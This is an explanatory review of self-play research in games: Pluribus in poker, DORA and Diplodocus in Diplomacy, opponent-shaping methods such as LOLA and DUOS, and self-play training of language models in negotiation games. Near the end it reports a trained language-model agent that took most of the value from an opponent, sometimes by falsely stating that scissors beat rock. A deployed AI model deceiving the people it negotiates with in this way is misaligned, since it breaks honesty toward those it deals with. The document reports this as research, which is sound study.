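| Players | Hands | Pluribus's winnings per 1,000 hands, in big blinds | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| One Pluribus, five professionals | 10,000 | 48 | 25 |
| Five copies of Pluribus, one professional | 10,000 | 32 | 15 |

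These figures include a correction that removes some of the luck. The first result is 1.9 standard errors above zero, which is significant in a one-sided test (p = 0.028) but would have narrowly missed the usual 5 percent threshold in a two-sided test. For the second result, two professionals played 5,000 hands each and both lost, which makes it less likely that Pluribus was just lucky.

The first format is the better test of self-play, because Pluribus faced five players it had never trained with. Thirteen professionals took part over 12 days, with cash incentives to play well. Each player kept the same alias throughout, so the professionals could study how Pluribus played. Pluribus never adapted to them. Its winnings were fairly steady, which suggests that the professionals didn't find a weakness to exploit.

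Pluribus didn't need to follow the professionals' habits either. It often opened a betting round with a bet after ending the previous one with a call, which players traditionally consider a mistake.

No theorem guaranteed this success with six players. Brown and Sandholm also doubted that an equilibrium was the right goal, because if each player independently picks an equilibrium to follow, their combined strategies may not form one, as in the coordination game. Their example was the Lemonade Stand Game, in which players choose points on a ring and try to be as far apart as possible. Any even spacing is an equilibrium, but there are infinitely many, so players who choose separately may not end up evenly spaced. Brown and Sandholm therefore aimed to beat strong human players.

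Hold'em may be unusually easy for self-play among multiplayer games. *Beyond Reasoning* (2025), on the bidding game Liar's Poker, points out that most hold'em players fold in the first betting round, which leaves two players in a large share of hands. This fits MacQueen and Wright's conjecture that strong hold'em play resembles a collection of two-player contests. Early folding can't be the whole explanation, though, because all six players may still have to act in the first round.

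### Orders and scores in Diplomacy

Diplomacy's map of Europe has 75 regions, 34 of which are supply centres. Each of the seven players starts with three or four centres and one army or fleet for each, and a player who controls 18 centres wins. In the no-press version, also called Gunboat, players can't talk to each other and can show their intentions only through their moves.

All players write their orders at the same time. A unit can hold its position, move, support another unit, or carry an army across water. Two allies who want to take a region from a single defending unit must send one unit in and use the other to support exactly that move. If both move in, they block each other, and if both give support, nobody attacks. Either ally could make the move, but they have to agree, without talking, on which one will.

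Games between experienced players often end in a draw, because the others join forces to stop anyone from reaching 18 centres. One common rule shares the point equally among the survivors. The research programs below mostly used sum-of-squares scoring, which gives player i

Cᵢ² / (C₁² + C₂² + … + C₇²),

where Cᵢ is the number of centres that player i controls. Suppose three players survive with 17, 10 and 7 centres. The squares are 289, 100 and 49, which add up to 438, so the scores are about 0.66, 0.23 and 0.11. An outright winner gets the whole point.

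Sum-of-squares scoring gives players a reason to attack the leader together even when nobody is about to win. If the player with 10 centres takes one from the leader, its score rises from 0.228 to 0.284, and the player with 7 centres also gains slightly. Taking a centre from the weakest player instead would raise its score only to 0.271.

### How DORA learned without human games

A Diplomacy player often has more than 10²⁰ possible actions on a turn, each a complete set of orders for all of the player's units. Earlier programs chose actions by imitating people. Gray, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *Human-Level Performance in No-Press Diplomacy via Equilibrium Search*, trained a network on 46,148 online games and combined it with a search of the current turn. Their program, SearchBot, played 116 anonymous games against people and won an average of 26.6 percent of the one point shared in each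 game, compared with 14.3 percent for an equal share among seven players. Its value head predicts all seven players' scores and forces them to add up to 1, a constraint that Petosa and Balch's network has to learn from examples.

Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, did without the human games. Their program, DORA, has one network that predicts the seven players' scores in a position and another that proposes actions. On each turn of a self-play game, it does the following:

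1. The proposal network samples 250 actions for each player, and the program keeps the 50 most likely.
2. The program looks for an equilibrium of the current turn, treating the predicted scores in the resulting position as the payoffs.
3. It searches for better actions outside this set, adds any that it finds and computes the equilibrium again.
4. The players choose their actions from the equilibrium, apart from occasional random exploration.
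5. The program trains the value network towards the average score vector in the equilibrium, and the proposal network towards the equilibrium's probabilities.

AlphaZero trains its value head on the final result of the game, whereas DORA mainly trains its value network on predictions for one turn later. DORA first trains briefly on final results, which gives those predictions a reasonable starting point.

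The second step uses regret matching, which gives each action a probability in proportion to its regret and ignores actions with negative regret. The program repeats this 256 times. In each round, it samples an action for every player and compares what each of a player's actions would have earned with the average of the player's current mixture. Here is one round, in simplified form, for a player with three actions:

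| Action | Regret before | Probability | Payoff this round | Regret after | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.06 | 75% | 0.20 | 0.08 | 47% |
| B | 0.02 | 25% | 0.12 | −0.04 | 0% |
| C | −0.03 | 0% | 0.30 | 0.09 | 53% |

The player's mixture earns 0.75 × 0.20 + 0.25 × 0.12 = 0.18 on average. Action C would have earned 0.12 more, so its regret rises by 0.12 and the player starts using it.

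Regret matching can't add actions to the set, so the third step uses double oracle. This method looks for the best reply to the current equilibrium among all available actions, adds it to the set and repeats. DORA can't check every action in Diplomacy, so during training it tries 1,000 variations on good actions it already has, each changing the orders of a few neighbouring units.

In one game, France's position looked strong, but Austria could drive back the French army with exactly two of its more than four million legal actions. A random sample of 1,000 of those actions would almost certainly have missed both. After training with local variations, DORA's proposal network suggested the right reply by itself.

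Bakhtin and colleagues first tested DORA on France vs. Austria, a two-player version of Diplomacy with the same map and rules. This let them test how DORA handled the large number of possible actions without the added problem of more than two players. DORA played 26 games against five leading players, including the one ranked first in the world at this version on webDiplomacy. It won all 13 games as Austria and scored 73 percent as France, the weaker side. After a correction for luck, its overall score was 78 percent.

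Even so, a program trained specifically to beat DORA at this version won about 90 percent of their games. As with superhuman Go programs, self-play produced a very strong player that was still far from equilibrium.

### One agent among six strangers

For the seven-player game, Bakhtin and colleagues played one agent against six copies of another. DipNet is an older program that imitates people. HumanDNVI-NPU is trained much like DORA, but it starts from networks trained on human games and takes its candidate actions from a model of human play throughout training. The table gives the lone agent's average score in percent.

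| Lone agent | Against six DipNet | Against six SearchBot | Against six DORA | Against six HumanDNVI-NPU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DipNet | – | 0.8 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| SearchBot | 49.4 | – | 1.1 | 0.5 |
| DORA | 22.8 | 11.0 | – | 2.2 |
| HumanDNVI-NPU | 45.6 | 36.3 | 3.2 | – |

The agents based on human play scored almost nothing when playing against six copies of DORA. A single DORA scored more than an equal share against copies of DipNet, the weakest of the four, but less than that against copies of SearchBot.

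If each agent had a single level of strength, the stronger of any two should score more than 14.3 percent, an equal share among seven players, when it plays alone against six copies of the weaker. SearchBot and DipNet fit this pattern, since SearchBot scores 49.4 percent alone against six copies of DipNet, and DipNet scores 0.8 percent alone against six copies of SearchBot. DORA and SearchBot don't fit it, because each scores less than an equal share when it plays alone against six copies of the other. The same is true of DORA and HumanDNVI-NPU.

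Two runs of DORA with different random seeds also did badly against each other. One scored 7.5 percent against six copies of the other, and the other scored 3.2 percent against six copies of the first. Both were trained the same way, without human data, so the problem isn't specific to playing with people.

Bakhtin and colleagues suggest that Diplomacy has many equilibria and that each run settled near a different one, as in the coordination game. Agents from different runs might, for example, have learned opposite habits about which ally moves in and which gives support.

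### A penalty for unusual play

If the difficulty is that people use only some of the possible conventions, a program could learn which ones from their games. Simply starting from a human-trained network isn't enough, because self-play can drift away from it. Jacob and colleagues had introduced a method called piKL, which keeps pulling the program back. It lowers a player's payoff when its policy differs from a model of human play:

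adjusted payoff = uᵢ(πᵢ, π₋ᵢ) − λ · KL(πᵢ ‖ τᵢ).

Here πᵢ is the player's policy, π₋ᵢ stands for the other players' policies, and τᵢ is the policy of a network that imitates people. The distance between the two policies is

KL(π ‖ τ) = sum over actions a of π(a) · log(π(a) / τ(a)),

which is 0 if they are identical. The number λ sets the size of the penalty. After enough rounds of planning, piKL makes the probability of an action a proportional to

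τ(a) · exp(Q(a) / λ),

where Q(a) is the action's average payoff. Suppose people choose A 90 percent of the time and B 10 percent of the time, but B earns 0.05 more.

| λ | Probability of B |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 15% |
| 0.01 | 94% |
| 0.0001 | almost 100% |

With a small λ, the program gives up very little to play like a person. But if A and B earn the same, it chooses A 90 percent of the time for any nonzero λ. The penalty can therefore determine which of several equally good conventions the program follows. During self-play, the other copies also favor the human convention, which makes it the better choice for all of them.

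*Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2022) extended this to DiL-piKL, which draws λ at random for each player in every round of planning. The program therefore plans against a mixture of opponents, from players who closely imitate human habits to players who mostly maximise their scores. It chooses its own move with a low λ. In the tests, it drew λ from 0.0001, 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1 and played with 0.0001, except on the first turn, when it used larger values to make its openings more varied and human-like.

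DiL-piKL keeps each player's regret low when the payoffs include the penalty. In two-player zero-sum games, its policies also converge to the single equilibrium of the penalised game. This convergence result doesn't extend to seven-player Diplomacy, so the evidence there has to come from experiments.

### The tournament with 62 people

Bakhtin and colleagues used DiL-piKL in place of regret matching to train two versions of a new agent, Diplodocus. Diplodocus-High trained with larger penalties on average than Diplodocus-Low. They entered both in a 200-game no-press tournament with 62 people, from beginners to experts. Each game had one agent and six people, who knew that an agent was playing but not which player it was. The organisers paid people by the hour to discourage collusion.

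The other two agents were DORA and BRBot, which had learned the best reply to a model of human play.

| Agent | Games | Average score | Standard error | Elo rank among 43 regular players |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | 50 | 27% | 4% | 1 |
| Diplodocus-Low | 50 | 26% | 4% | 3 |
| BRBot | 50 | 23% | 4% | 6 |
| DORA | 50 | 13% | 3% | 32 |

Both versions of Diplodocus had higher average scores than anyone who played more than two games. But the best regular human players averaged 25 percent over 13 games and 22 percent over 57, so the tournament doesn't settle whether Diplodocus is better than the best people, as Bakhtin and colleagues acknowledge. Diplodocus-High's 14-point lead over DORA is almost three standard errors, but its 4-point lead over BRBot is less than one.

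The agents' results against other programs were clearer. Against a varied set of opponents, the two versions of Diplodocus scored 28 and 29 percent, BRBot 18 percent and DORA 13 percent, each with a standard error of 1 point. This comparison may have favoured Diplodocus, because six of the eight opponent programs were built around human play, five of them planning with DiL-piKL and one with an older method.

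Three expert players also reviewed games without knowing which agent had played them. Each named a version of Diplodocus as the strongest, but they disagreed about which one. One expert called Diplodocus-Low "exceptional", while another found it "very weak".

### Different conventions or too little training?

Another possible cause of DORA's poor results in seven-player games is that its value network misjudges positions it rarely saw in training. An agent that has trained only against itself rarely sees the positions that unfamiliar opponents bring about, so two separately trained agents could do badly against each other even if neither had settled into an equilibrium. More exploration or longer training might fix this without any human data.

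In Bakhtin and colleagues' experiments, a version of DORA trained from scratch without double oracle scored only 3.5 percent against six copies of SearchBot. After the original 300,000 training updates, another 60,000 with double oracle raised the score to 8.0 percent. Better exploration therefore helped DORA even against opponents that followed human conventions. Seven-player training also required so much computation that the researchers used smaller networks and trained without double oracle at first.

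The experts who reviewed the tournament games also found ordinary mistakes. One wrote that DORA made "easily avoidable blunders even when working alone", which a difference in conventions can't explain. Another noticed that DORA didn't seem to account for revenge. As Turkey, for example, it repeatedly expected Russia not to attack. A search based only on future payoffs would make this kind of mistake.

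But starting from human play and training for longer didn't remove the problem. DNVI, a version of DORA that started from human-trained networks, scored 15 percent against the varied set of programs, compared with 28 or 29 percent for Diplodocus. HumanDNVI-NPU's score against six copies of SearchBot fell from 36.3 percent after 50,000 updates to 28.4 percent after 300,000. Self-play seems to have moved it away from strategies that worked with human-like players.

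In their work on SearchBot, Gray and colleagues ran regret matching several times independently in the same positions, starting each time from the same human-trained network, and combined the resulting strategies. The combination was about as close to equilibrium as the separate strategies were. So independent searches can be compatible when they share a model of how people play, at least within a single turn.

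The evidence for incompatible habits is therefore fairly strong, but it doesn't show that these habits are different equilibria. Nobody can compute an exact best response in seven-player Diplomacy, and DORA was easy to exploit even in the two-player version, where theory supports its self-play approach. Limited training probably explains some of DORA's weakness, but the results of DNVI and HumanDNVI-NPU suggest that more self-play alone wouldn't have made it a good partner for people.

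The success of Diplodocus doesn't fully separate the two explanations either, because its model of human play supplies both conventions and sensible actions to try. Bakhtin and colleagues found that training with this model no longer needed double oracle.

### Later agents and language models

Despite the penalty, Diplodocus sometimes played in ways that people didn't. In *AI Finds A Way* (2026), the expert player Markus Zijlstra says it often abandoned areas that people would consider vital and pushed into ones that were easier to defend. Zijlstra suspects that experienced players could improve their average results by copying one of its unusual strategies. He dislikes the risk of throwing away a promising game, though a player who maximises the average score should accept it.

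Zijlstra also worked on Cicero, Meta's 2022 agent for full-press Diplomacy, in which players negotiate in ordinary language. Cicero combined a language model with planning based on piKL. It needed human data for the conversation as well as the moves, because a program that invented its own language in self-play couldn't negotiate with people.

More recently, *DipLLM* (2025) fine-tuned Llama 3 8B, a fairly small general-purpose language model, to play no-press Diplomacy. Each training example contains the orders already chosen for some units, the next unit's order and an estimate of that order's value. The model can therefore choose one unit's order at a time, from about 26 options on average, instead of considering every combination of orders.

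Models without this kind of training struggled at first. In *SPIN-Bench* (March 2025), only o1-preview, o1 and GPT-4o could win a minimal, single-player version of Diplomacy within 20 game years. *Democratizing Diplomacy* (August 2025) reported that models with 24 billion parameters could play full-press games through to a win for about a dollar a game. It used a framework designed to let any model play, so the difference between the two results doesn't measure progress in the models alone.

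That project's scoring changes the game as well. A player who survives to the end without winning gets one point for each year survived plus one for each supply centre. If a game lasts 20 years, a survivor with 3 centres scores 23 and one with 15 centres scores 35. Under sum-of-squares scoring, the second player's share would be 25 times the first's. The new scores also don't add to a constant, since eliminating a player early lowers the total. They reward survival much more than sum-of-squares scoring does, so they can't be compared with Diplodocus's percentages.

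Research on poker has also continued, but some of its measures are weak indicators of playing strength. *Beyond Game Theory Optimal* (2025) compared several regret-minimisation methods in situations with three to six players, and the Monte Carlo version generally came closest to a reference strategy. That reference was a rule of thumb that treats a hand's chances against each opponent as independent, and matching it closely doesn't necessarily mean winning money.

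*Interactive Benchmarks* (2026) ranks language models by the chips they accumulate over many hands of no-limit hold'em. Chips are the payoff that players care about, but a model can gain them by exploiting weak opponents, so its total depends on which opponents it faces.

Short matches are also very noisy. *Implicit Strategic Optimization* (2026) tested models in six-player hold'em and in two-player matches of 100 hands each against Slumbot, a strong poker program. In the two-player matches, average returns ranged from a loss of 5.7 big blinds per hand to a gain of 2.4. GPT-5-mini made the largest gain, while the larger GPT-5 lost 0.7.

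A player who folded every hand would lose only 0.75 big blinds per hand on average. Pluribus's win rate against five professionals had a standard error of 0.025 big blinds per hand, after 10,000 hands and a correction for luck. Over 100 hands, that error would have been ten times as large, and larger still without the correction, so the Slumbot matches can't reliably rank the models. They are also weak evidence of what current models can do, because GPT-5 and the other models in them date from 2025. The Pluribus matches and the Diplodocus tournament are still much better evidence about play against people.

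## Self-play when players can gain together

In poker and Diplomacy, the players divide a fixed total. When the total can grow or shrink, self-play can also leave every agent worse off than when training started, even though each one keeps adjusting its play to raise its own payoff.

### The prisoner's dilemma in numbers

The standard example is the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, use these payoffs:

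| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Row cooperates** | −1, −1 | −3, 0 |
| **Row defects** | 0, −3 | −2, −2 |

If Row cooperates with probability p and Column with probability q, Row's average payoff is

2q − p − 2.

Cooperating lowers a player's own score by 1 and raises the other player's by 2. Each player therefore scores higher by defecting, whatever the other does. Mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium of a single round, although both players would prefer mutual cooperation. Two players who choose at random average −1.5 each, so learning to defect leaves them both worse off, at −2.

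Repeating the game makes cooperation possible. Tit-for-tat is a strategy that cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's last move. Cooperating against it lowers a player's payoff by 1 now and raises it by 2 in the next round. This is worthwhile when 2γ is more than 1, where γ is the discount factor. Foerster and colleagues set γ to 0.96, so cooperating with tit-for-tat gains 2 × 0.96 − 1 = 0.92. Two tit-for-tat players are in equilibrium and get −1 per round, while the equilibrium between two players who always defect gives them −2.

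Self-play usually ends in defection because agents don't start out as tit-for-tat players. Suppose Column's chance of cooperating is higher by r after Row cooperates than after Row defects. Cooperating once then changes Row's total payoff by

2γr − 1,

which is positive only if r is above 0.52. Early in training the agents act almost at random, so r is close to 0 and each agent learns to cooperate less.

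Either agent could give the other a reason to cooperate by returning favours more reliably. But an ordinary learning program follows the gradient of its own payoff, the direction in which small policy changes raise that payoff fastest, and calculates it as if the other agent's policy were fixed. Under that assumption, returning a favour lowers the program's payoff by 1 and has no effect on what the other agent learns. Foerster and colleagues call such a program a naive learner. In 50 training runs with exact gradients, pairs of naive learners ended with an average payoff of −1.98 per round.

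### Shaping what the other agent learns

Foerster and colleagues' alternative, LOLA, anticipates one learning step by the opponent. Let θ₁ and θ₂ be the two agents' parameters and V₁ and V₂ their expected payoffs. A naive learner changes θ₁ by

δ · ∇₁V₁,

where ∇₁ is the gradient with respect to θ₁ and δ is the step size. LOLA adds

δη · (∇₂V₁)ᵀ ∇₁∇₂V₂.

The factor ∇₂V₁ measures how much agent 1 would gain from a change in agent 2's policy. The factor ∇₁∇₂V₂ measures how agent 1's policy affects the direction in which agent 2 learns, and η is the size of agent 2's expected step. Influencing an opponent's learning in this way is called opponent shaping.

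A simplified case shows the effect. Suppose Column cooperates half the time whatever happens, and Row is not yet returning favours, so Row's own r is 0. Raising r would make Row cooperate more often, which costs it γ × ½ = 0.48 per unit of r. A naive learner therefore has no reason to raise it. But each unit of r also raises Column's gain from cooperating by 2γ = 1.92, and each unit of cooperation by Column is worth 2 to Row. LOLA's gradient for r is

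−0.48 + 2 × 1.92 × η = −0.48 + 3.84η,

so Row starts returning favours if η is above 0.125.

In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, pairs of LOLA agents averaged −1.06 per round over 50 runs, and their policies were consistent with tit-for-tat 81 percent of the time. According to *AI Finds A Way*, this surprised the researchers, who had not built the strategy in. A separate experiment paired the two learning rules:

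| | Column learns naively | Column uses LOLA |
|---|---|---|
| **Row learns naively** | −1.99, −1.99 | −1.54, −1.28 |
| **Row uses LOLA** | −1.28, −1.54 | −1.04, −1.04 |

Each player does better with LOLA whichever rule the other uses. A more elaborate version, built on the assumption that its opponent uses LOLA, did no better. It scored −1.17 against plain LOLA, while plain LOLA scored −1.04 against a copy of itself.

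The researchers also used the Coin Game, in which a red and a blue agent move around a grid collecting coins. An agent earns 1 point for any coin it collects, but if the coin is the other agent's colour, the other agent loses 2 points. Naive learners took every coin they could. About 80 percent of the coins that LOLA agents collected were their own colour. This fell to about 60 percent when they had to estimate the opponent's parameters from its moves instead of reading them directly.

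LOLA is limited by needing those parameters. It also assumes a naive opponent, which is wrong when both agents use LOLA. *COLA* (2022) describes the resulting behaviour as "arrogant", because each agent expects to shape the other without having to adapt in return. Large networks are also a problem for LOLA, because the computation it requires grows with the square of the number of parameters, as Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) point out in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*.

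### Shaping an opponent from the outside

An agent can also learn to shape an opponent without calculating the opponent's gradients. One approach treats a long series of games as one larger game. The opponent updates its policy after each game, while the shaping agent updates only at the end of the series and maximises its total payoff. The shaping agent can therefore learn to accept a lower payoff in an early game if this changes the opponent's later play in its favour.

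*Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi, 2025) applied this to Gemma 2 2B, a small language model. Each series consisted of five games of 20 rounds. The shaper's prompt contained the last pair of moves and a count of how often each pair had occurred, while the ordinary learner's contained only the last pair. The table gives average payoffs per round after training.

| Game | Two ordinary learners | Shaper | Shaper's opponent |
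|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 1.00 each | 3.96 | 0.10 |
| Chicken | 2.00 each | 2.98 | 1.01 |
| Stag hunt | 1.30 each | 3.96 | 3.96 |

In chicken, each player wants to go straight while the other swerves, but both do badly if neither swerves. In the stag hunt, both players do best by hunting a stag together, but hunting a hare alone is safer. Ordinary learners settled on hunting hares in 90 percent of runs, but adding a shaper led them to hunt stags.

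The shaper was maximising its own payoff in all three games. This helped its opponent in the stag hunt, where the best result for one player is also the best for the other. In the prisoner's dilemma it hurt the opponent, which ended with 0.10 per round when always defecting would have guaranteed it at least 1. These experiments show how badly an ordinary learner can be misled, but not that the same strategy would work against a more careful opponent.

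A newer method, DUOS, learns the update rule itself. In *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games*, Lee, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a network that takes as input an agent's own payoffs and the moves in the last match, then adjusts the agent's chance of cooperating in each situation. During testing, the network had no access to the opponent's policy, parameters or payoffs.

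Across 50 matches of 20 rounds each, DUOS led a naive learner to cooperate in 92.9 percent of rounds by the end, while DUOS itself cooperated in only 16.4 percent. When the researchers replayed the matches with DUOS fixed to its final policy from the start, the naive learner cooperated in 14.1 percent. The learner's cooperation therefore depended on how DUOS changed its play over time.

Two copies of DUOS both cooperated in 93.4 percent of rounds, and agents from different training runs behaved similarly. But self-play made up 40 percent of the original training mixture, and in those games the researchers rewarded each copy with the average of the two payoffs, so DUOS had trained with copies that shared its interests. In the Coin Game, where the researchers had to use a simpler form of the rule, DUOS learned to update almost exactly like an ordinary learner and came third of five methods.

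In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) used standard reinforcement learning to train agents to maximise only their own payoffs, and the agents learned to cooperate. Each agent played half of its 100-round games against another learning agent and half against randomly chosen fixed strategies. It had to work out from the moves which kind of opponent it faced.

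Agents trained in this mixture learned to cooperate with each other. Agents trained only against other learners ended up defecting, as did agents that were given their opponent's identity. So cooperation depended both on variety among opponents and on having to infer who the opponent was.

Weis and colleagues explain this in three steps, which they tested separately. First, an agent trained against varied fixed strategies learned to adapt within a game. Second, a new agent trained against a frozen copy of the first learned to exploit it by making cooperation the first agent's best response while giving little in return. Third, when two such exploiters trained against each other, each pushed the other to cooperate, and eventually both did. The evidence comes from one simple game with two actions, but it fits the idea that self-play fails here partly because an agent meets too few kinds of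 opponent.

### Training a population with a shared plan

Another remedy trains a growing population of policies and chooses how to combine them. Policy-space response oracles (PSRO) applies the double oracle idea to policies for a whole game instead of actions for a single Diplomacy turn:

1. Each player starts with one policy.
2. The program plays every combination of the players' policies and records the average score vectors in a payoff table.
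3. It solves this table to get a distribution over the policies.
4. Each player trains a new policy that does as well as possible against the others under that distribution.
5. The program adds the new policies to the table and repeats from step 2.

In two-player zero-sum games, the distribution converges to a Nash equilibrium. *Multi-Agent Training beyond Zero-Sum with Correlated Equilibrium Meta-Solvers* (2021) introduces JPSRO, which extends the method to joint distributions. In step 3, JPSRO solves for a correlated equilibrium, or the weaker coarse correlated equilibrium, so the program can draw the players' policies jointly instead of independently.

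JPSRO converges to an equilibrium of this kind in finite games with any number of players and any payoffs. If no player can train a policy that improves on the current distribution, that distribution is by definition an equilibrium of the whole game. Otherwise, the algorithm adds the new policy to its table, which can happen only finitely many times because a finite game has finitely many deterministic policies. For a full correlated equilibrium, a player must also look for a better reply to each policy it might be told to play.

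Chicken shows what players can gain when a signal coordinates their moves. In Lee and colleagues' version, both players get 3 if they both swerve and 0 if they crash. If only one swerves, that player gets 1 and the other gets 4. In the equilibrium where each player tosses a coin to decide whether to swerve, both average 2. If a signal instead picks one of the three results without a crash, each with probability 1/3, and each player sees only its own move, both average 8/3, or about 2.67.

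Neither player gains by disobeying. A player told to go straight knows that the other will swerve. A player told to swerve knows that the other is equally likely to swerve or go straight, so swerving earns (3 + 1)/2 = 2 and going straight earns (4 + 0)/2 = 2.

The prisoner's dilemma is harder to fix this way. In a single round, defecting is better whatever signal a player receives, so mutual defection is the only correlated equilibrium. Repeating the game adds cooperative equilibria, but JPSRO may not find them. If both players start with a policy of always defecting, neither can train a better reply, and the process stops immediately. JPSRO therefore guarantees an equilibrium, but not necessarily a good one. Strangers also still lack the shared signal.

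### A negotiation game with an adjustable payoff

The examples so far differ in both rules and payoffs, so it is hard to isolate the effect of letting players gain together. In *Efficacy of Language Model Self-Play in Non-Zero-Sum Games*, Liao, Tomlin and Klein (2024) used a single game and changed only the players' objectives.

In Deal or No Deal, two players divide five to seven books, hats and balls. Each player has private values for the items, worth up to 10 points in total. The players exchange messages in ordinary language, and then each privately submits a claim. If the claims add up exactly to the available items, each player scores the value of the items they claimed, and otherwise both score zero.

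If the items give player 1 a score of X and player 2 a score of Y, player 1's payoff is

X + λY,

and player 2's is Y + λX. Setting λ to 0 gives the original, semi-competitive game. With λ at 1 the players share one payoff, and with λ at −1 the game is zero-sum.

Suppose the items are one book, two hats and three balls. Player 1 values a book at 4, a hat at 3 and a ball at 0, while player 2 values a book at 1, a hat at 0 and a ball at 3.

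| Player 1 gets | Player 2 gets | λ = 0 | λ = 1 | λ = −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| book, both hats | all balls | 10, 9 | 19, 19 | 1, −1 |
| both hats | book, all balls | 6, 10 | 16, 16 | −4, 4 |
| book, both hats, one ball | two balls | 10, 6 | 16, 16 | 4, −4 |
| no agreement | no agreement | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

With λ at 0 or 1, all three deals are better for both players than no agreement. With λ at −1, each deal leaves one player worse off than no agreement would.

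Liao and colleagues trained GPT-3.5, the most capable model the public could fine-tune at the time, with a simple loop:

1. The model plays 500 games against itself.
2. The program saves each game twice, once from each player's point of view, together with that player's payoff.
3. It keeps the records with above-average payoffs.
4. It fine-tunes the model to imitate them, and the new model plays the next 500 games.

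They repeated this up to ten times for each setting of λ. The prompt explained the rules but gave no example conversations. To test the trained models outside self-play, they collected 1,175 games between models and crowdworkers, whom they paid for each point earned.

| Setting | Opponent or partner | Average payoff before | Best average after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semi-competitive (λ = 0) | copy of itself | 0.4 | 5.8 |
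| Semi-competitive (λ = 0) | person | 0.8 | 4.9 |
| Cooperative (λ = 1) | copy of itself | 0.7 | 12.1 |
| Cooperative (λ = 1) | person | 4.6 | 11.6 |

The highest possible average scores in self-play are 7.5 for the semi-competitive game and 15 for the cooperative one. Agents trained by self-play often do badly with strangers, so the scores with people are the more surprising result. But the cooperative model's scores with people began to fall before the tenth round, which suggests that longer self-play might have made it a worse partner.

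### More agreements, not better bargains

The share of semi-competitive self-play games that ended in agreement rose from 6.8 percent before training to 96.4 percent afterwards, about a fourteenfold increase. The average payoff rose by about the same factor, so an agreement was worth roughly 6 points both before and after. In the cooperative game, agreements rose about thirteenfold and payoffs seventeenfold, so each agreement was also worth somewhat more on average.

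The results were similar in games with people. In the semi-competitive setting, the share of games ending in agreement rose from 13.3 to 76.5 percent. Across all those games, later rounds of training correlated with higher scores at 0.29, but the correlation was −0.04 when Liao and colleagues left out the games without an agreement. After training, only 49 percent of semi-competitive games and 38 percent of cooperative games with people ended in a deal where neither player could have scored higher without lowering the other's score.

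The untrained model often invented items or submitted claims that contradicted what it had just agreed to. Training reduced the share of messages with false or inconsistent statements from 27 to 6 percent in the semi-competitive game and from 24 to 4 percent in the cooperative game. Liao and colleagues conclude that the model mainly learned to follow the rules and keep track of the conversation.

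Fine-tuning GPT-3.5 on just 300 games between people gave it an average score of 4.8 against people, almost as high as after ten rounds of self-play. Two rounds of self-play after this fine-tuning raised the average to 5.7.

### Why the zero-sum version failed

With λ at −1, Liao and colleagues' model learned to reach agreements more often with a copy of itself but did not improve against GPT-4, a separate model. In preliminary tests with people, about 95 percent of games ended without an agreement.

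The researchers found that the model had learned to submit the items its opponent should receive instead of its own, a private convention like the opposite codes in Tiny Hanabi. If both players make this mistake, their claims still add up to the right total, so the convention works perfectly in self-play but fails with anyone else.

Self-play failed in the one version covered by the theory of two-player zero-sum games. The training loop imitates successful games rather than minimising regret or searching for an equilibrium, and this version produced few successful games to imitate. To get enough examples, the researchers also kept games in which the players agreed but scored zero, which rewarded agreement for its own sake.

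Agreement is also a poor goal in this version. A player who always claims every item scores 0 if the players don't agree and more than 0 if the opponent accepts. Both players can guarantee at least 0 this way, so the value of the game is 0 and a perfect player never needs to make a deal. So the low agreement rate is not a failure in itself. The lack of progress against GPT-4 is stronger evidence of failure, because an imperfect opponent should have offered chances to gain.

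### What later models and methods add

This early study trained a weak model, GPT-3.5. Without any training, GPT-4 averaged 4.3 in the semi-competitive game and 8.8 in the cooperative game, so a better model could already do much of what GPT-3.5 learned from self-play. The study leaves open whether a model that already follows the rules can learn to bargain well through self-play.

Piche and colleagues later got less encouraging results from training each agent on its own payoff. They trained several open language models in the repeated prisoner's dilemma and two negotiation games, and the models became greedy in every game. Some Qwen models briefly did better in the negotiation games before collapsing.

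In Trust-and-Split, one of these games, two players divide ten coins each round. Private rock-paper-scissors hands decide which player values each coin at 10 and which at 1, and the players exchange messages before making their claims. If the claims add up to more than ten, the game divides the coins in proportion to them, so a player who claims everything still gets at least half. This rule helps explain the difference from Deal or No Deal, where greed usually leaves both players with nothing.

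If both players always claim all ten coins, each gets five, worth 50 or 5 points, for an average of 27.5. If they always give all the coins to the one who values them more, each averages 50. Piche and colleagues compared three ways of training Qwen 2.5 7B to play this game:

| What each agent maximises | Against a similar agent | Against an own-payoff agent | Own-payoff opponent's score |
|---|---|---|---|
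| Its own payoff | 27.5 | 27.5 | 27.5 |
| The sum of both payoffs | 49.9 | 17.5 | 50.6 |
| Its own payoff, with Advantage Alignment | 41.6 | 26.2 | 30.0 |

Maximising the sum (λ = 1) works almost perfectly when both agents do it, but a greedy opponent can exploit it. In the prisoner's dilemma, for example, cooperating changes an agent's objective by −1 + 2λ, so an agent with λ = 1 gains by cooperating however its opponent behaves.

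Advantage Alignment is a form of opponent shaping cheap enough for language models. An action's advantage, A, measures how much better the result was than expected. In round t, the method replaces agent 1's advantage with

A₁,ₜ + βγ · A₂,ₜ · (γA₁,ₜ₋₁ + γ²A₁,ₜ₋₂ + …),

where β sets the strength of the effect. If recent rounds have gone well for agent 1, the sum in brackets is positive, and training reinforces actions that also help agent 2. If they have gone badly, the sum is negative and training favours actions that hurt agent 2. The agent learns to return favours and punish greed, much like tit-for-tat.

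Piche and colleagues then trained a new agent to maximise its own payoff against a frozen opponent. When the opponent was GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger language model set to use little reasoning, the new agent learned to take most of the value, sometimes by falsely stating that scissors beat rock. It learned to cooperate with agents trained using Advantage Alignment.

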